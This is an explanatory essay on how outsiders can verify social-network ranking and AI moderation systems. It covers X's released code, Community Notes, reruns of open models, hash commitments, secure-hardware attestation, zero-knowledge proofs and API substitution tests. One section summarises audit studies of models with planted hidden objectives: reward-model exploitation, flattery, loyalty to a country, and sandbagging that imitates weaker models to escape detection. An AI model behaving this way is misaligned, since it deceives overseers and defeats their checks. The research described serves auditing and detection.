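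Musk had promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). A major update came on 15 May, about 16 weeks after the January release. X's release notes (2026) describe a small version of Phoenix that outsiders can run, and code for classifiers that detect spam and other violations. Roberg, a developer, found that the code around the model didn't compile. The code referred to more than 60 missing items, many of them parameters whose values X had removed. In one file for a policy classifier, someone had deleted part of a condition and left the rest as invalid code.

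The release of 13 August was much more useful. It included the point values and more of the filters, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began to show some users whether it had labelled their accounts or posts in ways that might limit their reach. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X said it wanted to let users check whether they were being restricted and whether the system was fair.

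One blogger's findings support X's case. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) reports that the August code exempts some replies from a check for coordinated reply spam. The check skips replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, as well as replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and officials. These exemptions may be sensible, and anyone can now dispute them with X, whereas Meta kept similar information about its cross-check lists secret for years.

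Thickstun and Lazzaroni were commenting on the January release, and X has since answered part of their criticism. But it still hasn't published the model it actually uses, which is a serious gap. Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that the live system uses a larger version of Phoenix than the published one, so a slant in the live version might not appear in the published one. X also left out the prompts for its spam classifier.

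In July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to let outsiders check that it matches the live system, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026).

### What researchers found in 615,000 lines of code

In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer, two researchers at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, published a detailed audit of X's code. They examined the older repository as X had left it in September 2025, so their findings don't cover the 2026 releases.

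They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code or data behind it, instead of trying to read all 615,000 lines. They set aside code that the feed no longer used. For each remaining component, they recorded whether outsiders could inspect everything, the logic but not the values, only the request to an unpublished service, or only the component's name.

One example is a reply by a paying subscriber that X's system scores for someone who doesn't follow the subscriber. The code drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, and outsiders can check that rule completely. An unpublished model then predicts 15 kinds of reaction. The system multiplies the predictions by point values, but all 30 values are set to zero in the published code. Those values would give every post a score of zero, so X must use others in practice. The code also multiplies the score by 0.75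 because the reader doesn't follow the subscriber and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of it. X can override both multipliers without changing the code.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends, where working code depends on something X hadn't published. Several concern Grok, which can label posts as spam or low quality by criteria the code doesn't define. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. A comment in the code describes this label as only for statistics, and nothing in the published code uses it for ranking. But the system can record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it served each user, and outsiders can't tell whether unpublished services use those records.

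Published code can also lead to false accusations. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to parameters in old files that the 2025 feed no longer used. Some belonged to filters against posts from competitors' accounts and links to competitors' sites. An outsider who searched the code for the word "competitor" could have accused X of favouring itself with a filter it might no longer run.

X had also removed the explicit boosts for subscribers from the feed. But it still gave the ranking model data on whether an author had paid for a checkmark, and the code doesn't show how much this affected the score.

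The audit therefore didn't find self-serving tuning and couldn't have ruled it out. It is more useful as a guide to what researchers should request under Article 40 of the DSA. For example, they could ask X for the scores of the same posts with and without the author's checkmark. Grok's weights and prompts wouldn't be enough to reproduce past decisions without the stored labels, because Grok labels each post once and might label it differently the next time.

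### Community Notes

X is far more open about Community Notes, which lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate the notes, and an algorithm selects which ones everyone sees. X publishes the algorithm's code and parameters, along with the notes and ratings under contributors' pseudonyms.

The algorithm looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that contributor *u* gives to note *n* as

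$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The first term is a general average, and $i_u$ measures how generous the contributor is. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note fits the contributor's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other three terms. In the basic version, X shows the note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

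Suppose 80 of a note's 100 raters lean one way and 20 lean the other. All are equally generous, the general average is 0.2, and the two viewpoints are +1 and −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group who find it helpful | 80% | 100% |
| Smaller group who find it helpful | 80% | 0% |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Helpfulness, $i_n$ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Result | Shown | Not shown |

A simple vote would treat the notes alike, but the algorithm shows only the one that both groups like. The real calculation estimates all the numbers together and adjusts them when there are few ratings. X combines several versions of this calculation.

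Outsiders can download the data for Community Notes on X, run the algorithm and check that its output matches the notes on the site, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023). He did not report how often the two matched across a large sample. Small differences in the calculation might change the result for notes close to the threshold for display.

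The published data also lets researchers judge the rule itself. Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and compared contributors' inferred viewpoints with political data from 13 countries. They found that the algorithm identified each country's main political divide but, by design, failed to moderate the most divisive posts. This is a serious weakness in the rule, but not evidence that X secretly changed it.

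X could still cheat by deleting some ratings before publishing the rest. A rerun would then reproduce the slanted result exactly. Contributors who kept a record of their own ratings could notice that some were missing, so a large deletion would be risky.

The For You feed would be much harder to open in this way than Community Notes, because it depends on what people read, click and block, whereas Community Notes depends on ratings that contributors know X will publish. A benefits office has an even stronger reason to keep its inputs private, but it could let claimants rerun the decision on their own records.

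### Running a moderation model at home

Outsiders can also check some verdicts with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, then generates reasoning and a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 3, from 2024, checks content against a list of hazards and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". An operator can use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold for it.

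Suppose the social network said it used one of these models and published its policy, settings and threshold. The author of the removed billing complaint could then check the decision:

1. Download the same version of the model.
2. Give it the same policy and the complaint, in the same format the network used.
3. Apply the same threshold and compare the verdict with the network's.

One mismatch would prove little, because rounding in the computer can make a model give different answers to the same request even with random choices switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, mainly because the server processed requests in groups of varying size. When they changed the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical.

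The outsider might also have a compressed copy of the model, or lack something the network's copy received, such as an attached picture or the author's name. Such differences could cause a mismatch on any one post, so a group of posts is much better evidence. If they caused mismatches in 2% of cases, 100 lawful critical posts would produce about two. If the published model removed one of the 100 posts and the network removed 20, there would be at least 19 mismatches, nearly all against the network's critics. The outsider would then know that the published model and settings didn't explain the removals.

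These models are far from perfect. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%. The test was strict, because the model had to apply several policies to each text and get all of them right. Meta reported that, in its own test, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4% of safe content. The two companies measured different things, so the figures don't show which model is better.

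When outsiders rerun the network's own model, consistency matters more than accuracy. The comparison is fair even if the model makes many mistakes, as long as it makes the same ones on both computers. The model's accuracy becomes more important when the network keeps its classifier secret and outsiders check its decisions with an open model. If Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4% of lawful critical posts and the network removed 20% of them, the difference would still be clear. But angry complaints are harder to judge than most safe content, so Llama Guard 3's error rate on them could easily be higher.

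Outsiders could also take a majority vote among models from rival companies. OpenAI's model might be lenient towards OpenAI, but Google and Meta have no obvious reason to train their models to be. If three models each made mistakes in 10% of cases, independently, the majority would be wrong in only 2.8%.

In practice, different models' mistakes aren't independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Using rivals' models therefore protects well against one company's self-interest, but poorly against a shared tendency to mistake angry complaints for harassment.

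### xAI's published prompts

xAI has published prompts for Grok since May 2025, after the "white genocide" incident. Anyone can read the instructions and compare each version with the previous one, which is how people could see that xAI had told Grok to assume the media were biased. A public history is also useful when a company deletes something. When Twitter removed the labels for Musk and the political parties from its ranking code in 2023, the deletion itself attracted attention.

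But xAI controls the published prompt history and decides when to update it and what to leave out. It could also change Grok's answers by retraining the model, altering its search results or having other software insert extra instructions. In 2025, Grok 4 searched for Musk's views although nothing in the prompt told it to. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July of that year on code outside the model.

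Publishing prompts makes it riskier to slant a model with a plain instruction in the prompt, which is the easiest method. It is much less useful against an operator willing to retrain the model. Published prompts help most when researchers also test the product every day. If its answers about Musk suddenly changed while the published prompt stayed the same, researchers would know that something other than the published prompt had caused the change.

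### Publishing the rules also helps people break them

Spammers can read published code too. Someone who knows that X's check ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers can post spam in those threads. Open weights help spammers even more, because a scammer can test thousands of versions of an ad until one passes, without the operator seeing the failed attempts.

Community Notes is vulnerable in a different way, to manipulation by its own raters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the system and found that if 5% to 20% of raters were dishonest, they could suppress helpful notes of their choice. Publishing the ratings may help outsiders find these raters, but it also helps the raters check whether their plan is working.

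Narayanan accepts that gaming is a risk but doesn't think it justifies secrecy in principle, since platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it. That is easier for a ranking formula than for a spam filter, which may stop working once spammers know how to avoid it. An operator could reasonably keep a spam prompt private while using it and publish it after replacing it.

### Can outsiders find a hidden objective?

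Outsiders can have a model's weights and still not understand the model. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no practical inspection would find. Experiments with real models offer more hope of finding such behaviour, at least when investigators have enough access.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models that score answers during training, even by exploiting their flaws. For example, it put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it queries, did not.

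One failure is weak evidence that queries can't work. But the three successful teams had big advantages. They could search the training data, which included documents describing the reward models' flaws, and study the model's internal activity for signs of the same idea. People who download X's code have neither the full-size model nor its training data, so they are in a worse position than those teams.

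Newer results are less clear about the value of weights. *AuditBench* (2026) uses 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being loyal to a country. An AI agent investigating them did best with tools that only sent queries, although tools for studying the models' internal activity sometimes helped. Behaviours that the researchers had planted by training on documents were easier to expose than those planted by training on demonstrations.

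*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that investigators couldn't reliably tell which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. Querying the models failed because the sandbagging ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Briefly retraining the models, which requires more than ordinary access, restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an investigator relying on it might have accused an innocent developer.

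Checking a harassment classifier is easier because the operator's interests suggest where to look. With the weights, testing a few hundred pairs of posts could reveal a general slant against the operator's critics, even if nobody understood how the model produced it. A favour for a single customer would be much harder to find. The training data might then be more useful than the weights, because it could still contain the examples that taught the model to treat that customer differently.

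## How can outsiders know that the version examined is the version in use?

Outsiders learn little from examining a classifier if the operator runs a different one on the public. X, for example, has published a smaller version of the ranking model it uses for its live feed. Gambling regulators face a similar problem, because a casino could profit by swapping an approved slot machine program for one that pays out less.

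### How regulators check slot machines

A testing laboratory examines a casino machine's software and computes its hash, a short string of characters that changes if the software is changed. The testing company GLI (2023) explains that an inspector can then compute the hash of the software in a machine on the casino floor and compare it with the laboratory's. GLI describes this as cumbersome and slow when there are many machines to check.

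The check is reliable only if the hash function is secure. According to the Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*, the commission fingerprints approved software with two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. For each function, researchers can construct two different files with the same fingerprint. A dishonest manufacturer could try to do this with an honest program and a crooked one, although matching both fingerprints at once would be harder. The commission's tool also supports the stronger SHA-256.

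Some regulators automate the comparison between the approved program and the one in use. Under rules from the Kansas Racing and Gaming Commission (2025), a central computer checks each gaming machine when it joins the network, and a machine that fails can't go into play without manual intervention. The central computer may use a table of expected answers, calculated from random starting values and replaced daily. Without the random values, a machine running an altered program could store the correct fingerprint and send it every time. Even with them, the machine could keep a copy of the approved program to calculate the answers while running a different one.

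Ontario's rules for games run on a central server are closer to what a classifier would need. *Part E*, from the province's gambling regulator, AGCO, requires the system to verify its software before startup, at regular intervals and whenever the regulator asks.

The checks used for slot machines would be difficult to copy for a moderation model. A laboratory that took a month to approve each version could not keep up with an operator that changed its model every week. Inspectors can open a slot machine, but a social network's classifier may run on thousands of servers, and the operator's own computers would calculate the fingerprint. A fingerprint of the weights would also stay the same if the operator changed the prompt, the threshold or the exemption list.

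### A public commitment and change log

An operator can at least fix what it claims to be using. It takes a file *m*, such as the model's weights, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes the hash of the two together:

$$c = H(m, r).$$

The hash is a commitment to the file. If a court later demands the file, the operator hands over the file *m* and the random number *r*, and the court recalculates the hash. A different file would give a different result. The random number stops people from working out the contents of a short file by guessing. Without it, an outsider could find a secret threshold by hashing every value from 0.00 to 1.00 until one matched.

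The operator would do best to commit separately to the weights, prompt, thresholds and exemption list, so that it could show a regulator the exemption list without revealing the model. It would publish each new commitment in a dated log with a short description of the change. If every entry includes the hash of the previous entry, the operator can't rewrite an old entry without altering all the later ones. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so outsiders need to compare their copies.

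These steps take almost no effort, even for a model that changes every week. But a commitment proves only that the operator had a certain file on a certain date, so outsiders still have to trust the operator to use that file.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can report which software they are running. The process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip.
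2. When the server starts, the chip fingerprints the software.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key.
4. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public list of approved software.

Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and record it in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Users' devices send data only to servers that attest to running software listed in the log. Researchers can inspect a release, check the log's consistency and start the release on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). However, Apple has published the source code for only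 some components. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any special access that would let staff bypass privacy protections, even during an outage.

Apple designed the system to protect privacy, not to show that its AI treats people alike. A social network could use the same method to show which classifier judged a post, provided the fingerprint covered the weights, prompt and thresholds. The network could still remove a post that the classifier had approved, but a user who received a signed copy of the verdict could prove that the removal contradicted it.

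Attestation slows the model down far less than a cryptographic proof does, but users have to trust whoever controls the chips' keys. For Private Cloud Compute, that is Apple, which also runs the service. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security company Trail of Bits, says this limits what attestation can guarantee to users. A network that bought chips from another company would not control the keys itself. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that users would then depend on that company's keys and firmware, and on its protection against attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour.

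The operator also has the servers in its own building, so unlike most remote hackers, it can carry out attacks that require physical access. In October 2025 researchers presented one such attack, TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from secure Intel and AMD hardware, including keys used for attestation.

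### Proving a verdict without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders don't have to trust the operator or a chip maker. According to Fortune (2023), Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois demonstrated such a proof for Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023, soon after Twitter released the code without the model's weights. Twitter could use the method to prove that its secret model had given a post a certain score. In *ZKML*, a paper from Kang's group, Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that companies can have legitimate reasons, including privacy, for not publishing weights.

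These proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying *A* by *B* gives *C*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can pick a random column of numbers *v* and test whether

$$A(Bv) = Cv.$$

If each table has 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a billion small multiplications, and the test takes about three million. In arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is about one in two billion for the prime used in one recent system.

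Proof systems for language models extend this idea to the whole computation. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then runs the model on a post, records the intermediate results, and produces a proof that they follow from the committed weights and the post. A program with the commitment, the post, the verdict and the proof can check that the verdict came from the committed weights without seeing them.

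The table compares three systems: FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic collaborators; *Sable* (Solberg, 2026); and the older zkLLM. The zkLLM figures come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds | 0.18 MB |
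| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, when proving many requests together | 17 seconds | 19 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | 141 MB |

*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests. An operator could easily repeat that step for a weekly update.

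Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If the policy and the post together came to that length, proving a million decisions would cost $64,000, while proving 300 would cost about $19. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, sampling for large streams of decisions, and secure hardware where people are willing to trust it.

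Proofs need exact integer arithmetic, whereas operators normally run models with rounded decimals. In Sable, the integer version of Qwen2.5 picked the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The operator would therefore have to use the integer version on the public too, or the proof would be about a different model from the one in use.

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply by default. That leaves most of a chatbot's reply unproven, but a moderation model may need only one token to answer "keep" or "remove". If the operator instead compares a score with a threshold, the proof has to cover both.

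Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them could leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, which outsiders could also rerun themselves.

Faster methods check only part of the computation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the operator commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals a small part of them for checking. Anchuri and colleagues report that committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12. However, the check could miss a small cheat in a part that isn't revealed.

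Song's method also checks random samples, and it lets operators keep using ordinary decimals. But by default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens. Song aims to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes made to the output after the company has run the full computation. Changing "keep" to "remove" would be such a change, so the method as it stands is poorly suited to detecting self-serving moderation.

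Even a full proof covers only what the commitment and the stated input include. If the operator could add a secret prompt that made the committed model remove a complaint, it could still truthfully prove that the model had removed it. Outsiders also have to trust the checking program. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs of its protocol but don't promise that the paper, the protocol and the running code match exactly. Godinot and colleagues note that cryptographic methods typically need the operator's active cooperation, so a regulator would probably have to require them.

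### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

Without the operator's help, outsiders can send the same prompts to two interfaces and test statistically whether the answers come from the same distribution. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University used this method to compare the Llama models that companies sold access to with the weights Meta had published. At 11 of 31 interfaces, the answers differed from those of the published weights. Such a difference doesn't prove that a company meant to deceive, because the company may have compressed the model to save money.

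*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the interface being checked. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, scores all the answers, and records where the interface's answer ranks. If the interface runs the same model as the copy, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. In comparisons among five open models, this test was better than two alternatives at detecting that one model had been completely replaced with another.

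Replacing the model for only some queries is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports tests in which a different model gave 10% of the answers and the tester could send 200 queries. The chance of detection ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the models and prompts, so an operator that replaced one answer in ten could often go undetected.

These tests need only a few hundred queries, but they suit chatbots better than moderation classifiers, because a paragraph contains many word choices that can help identify the model, while a verdict is one of two words. If an operator's public model differed from the auditors' version only on posts criticising the operator, a test using ordinary conversations would miss the difference. The tester also needs a trustworthy reference copy and, as with canary queries, has to hope the operator doesn't recognise the test.

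Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) goes further and says that judging a model by its output alone is unreliable. Anthropic has an interest in promoting its own alternative, but API-TAIL's weaker results support the claim.

### Rechecking 300 decisions

A regulator could combine these tools without requiring a proof of every decision. Suppose a social network commits to its classifier and gives every user a signed receipt with the verdict, the score, the version used and a fingerprint of the post. After the network has signed the receipts, the regulator picks some at random. For each one, the network must supply a proof or let an auditor rerun the committed version on the post.

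If a different version handled a share *s* of the decisions, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-s)^n.$$

If a different version handled a random 1% of decisions, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those decisions, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This chance is almost the same whether the network made a hundred thousand decisions or a billion.

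This assumes that a check always reveals the other version. If the auditor compares only the verdicts, and the two versions disagree on a fifth of posts, the 300 checks have a 45% chance of finding a mismatch. The auditor would need about 1,500 checks for a 95% chance. Comparing exact scores would avoid most of this problem, because different models rarely give a post the same score. However, the network's computation would have to be exactly repeatable.

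Random checks are likely to miss a version that the operator uses on only a few people. Suppose a social network makes a million decisions and uses a harsher version of its classifier for only 50 posts by a handful of journalists. If a regulator checks 300 decisions at random, it has about a 1.5% chance of including any of those posts. For a 95% chance, it would have to check about 58,000.

It would be much better to let people demand a check of the decision in their own case. If even one of the journalists did so, the network would have to admit using another version, fail to produce a proof, or contradict its own signature.

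Another defence is to make targeting difficult. One of Apple's design goals for Private Cloud Compute is "non-targetability", which means that an attacker shouldn't be able to target specific users without attempting to compromise the whole system. To help with this, a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Apple. A moderation system could similarly hide the author's name from the classifier. But the classifier still needs the text of the post, and a complaint about the network's billing shows that its author is a critic.

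### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known child sexual abuse images. Before uploading photos to iCloud, an iPhone would compare them with a list of fingerprints of such images. Nobody could read the list, so Apple would have had to convince the public that it contained only what Apple said it did. Apple would be able to examine an account's matching photos only after about 30 matches, and a person would review them before Apple reported anyone.

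The danger was that a government might add other pictures to the list, such as protest posters. Apple planned to include only fingerprints supplied independently by at least two child safety organisations operating under different governments, so that no single government could add a picture by pressuring its own organisation.

Apple also said it would ship the same encrypted list to every iPhone and publish a fingerprint of the whole list with each version of its software. Users could compare this fingerprint with the one on their own phone, so Apple couldn't secretly give a journalist a different list. An outside auditor could check that the list contained only entries the organisations had in common.

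Parts of this design would work for moderation. For example, a social network could require two independent bodies to approve each name on its exemption list, and let users confirm that the same list applied to everyone.

Critics answered that Apple could change the policy. More than 90 civil society groups asked it to drop the plan, warning that governments would press it to search for other material. A new law could require Apple to abandon the two-jurisdiction rule, or two governments could cooperate to add the same picture. Every phone would then have the same altered list, so the fingerprints would still match. Users might notice the fingerprint had changed, but it would also change with every legitimate update.

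Apple said it would refuse such demands. It delayed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it conceded much of the critics' case, telling a child safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to mass surveillance.

The same weakness applies when these tools are used on a moderation classifier. The social network from the first section could commit to its tuned harassment model, attest to every server that runs it, and prove that the model produced all 400 wrongful removals of critical posts. Every proof would be valid, because the tools verify which computation ran, not whether its rule is fair. Someone would still have to compare the model's error rates for critics and for everyone else to find the unfairness. The network could not then credibly claim that it had used a different model, because of the proofs.
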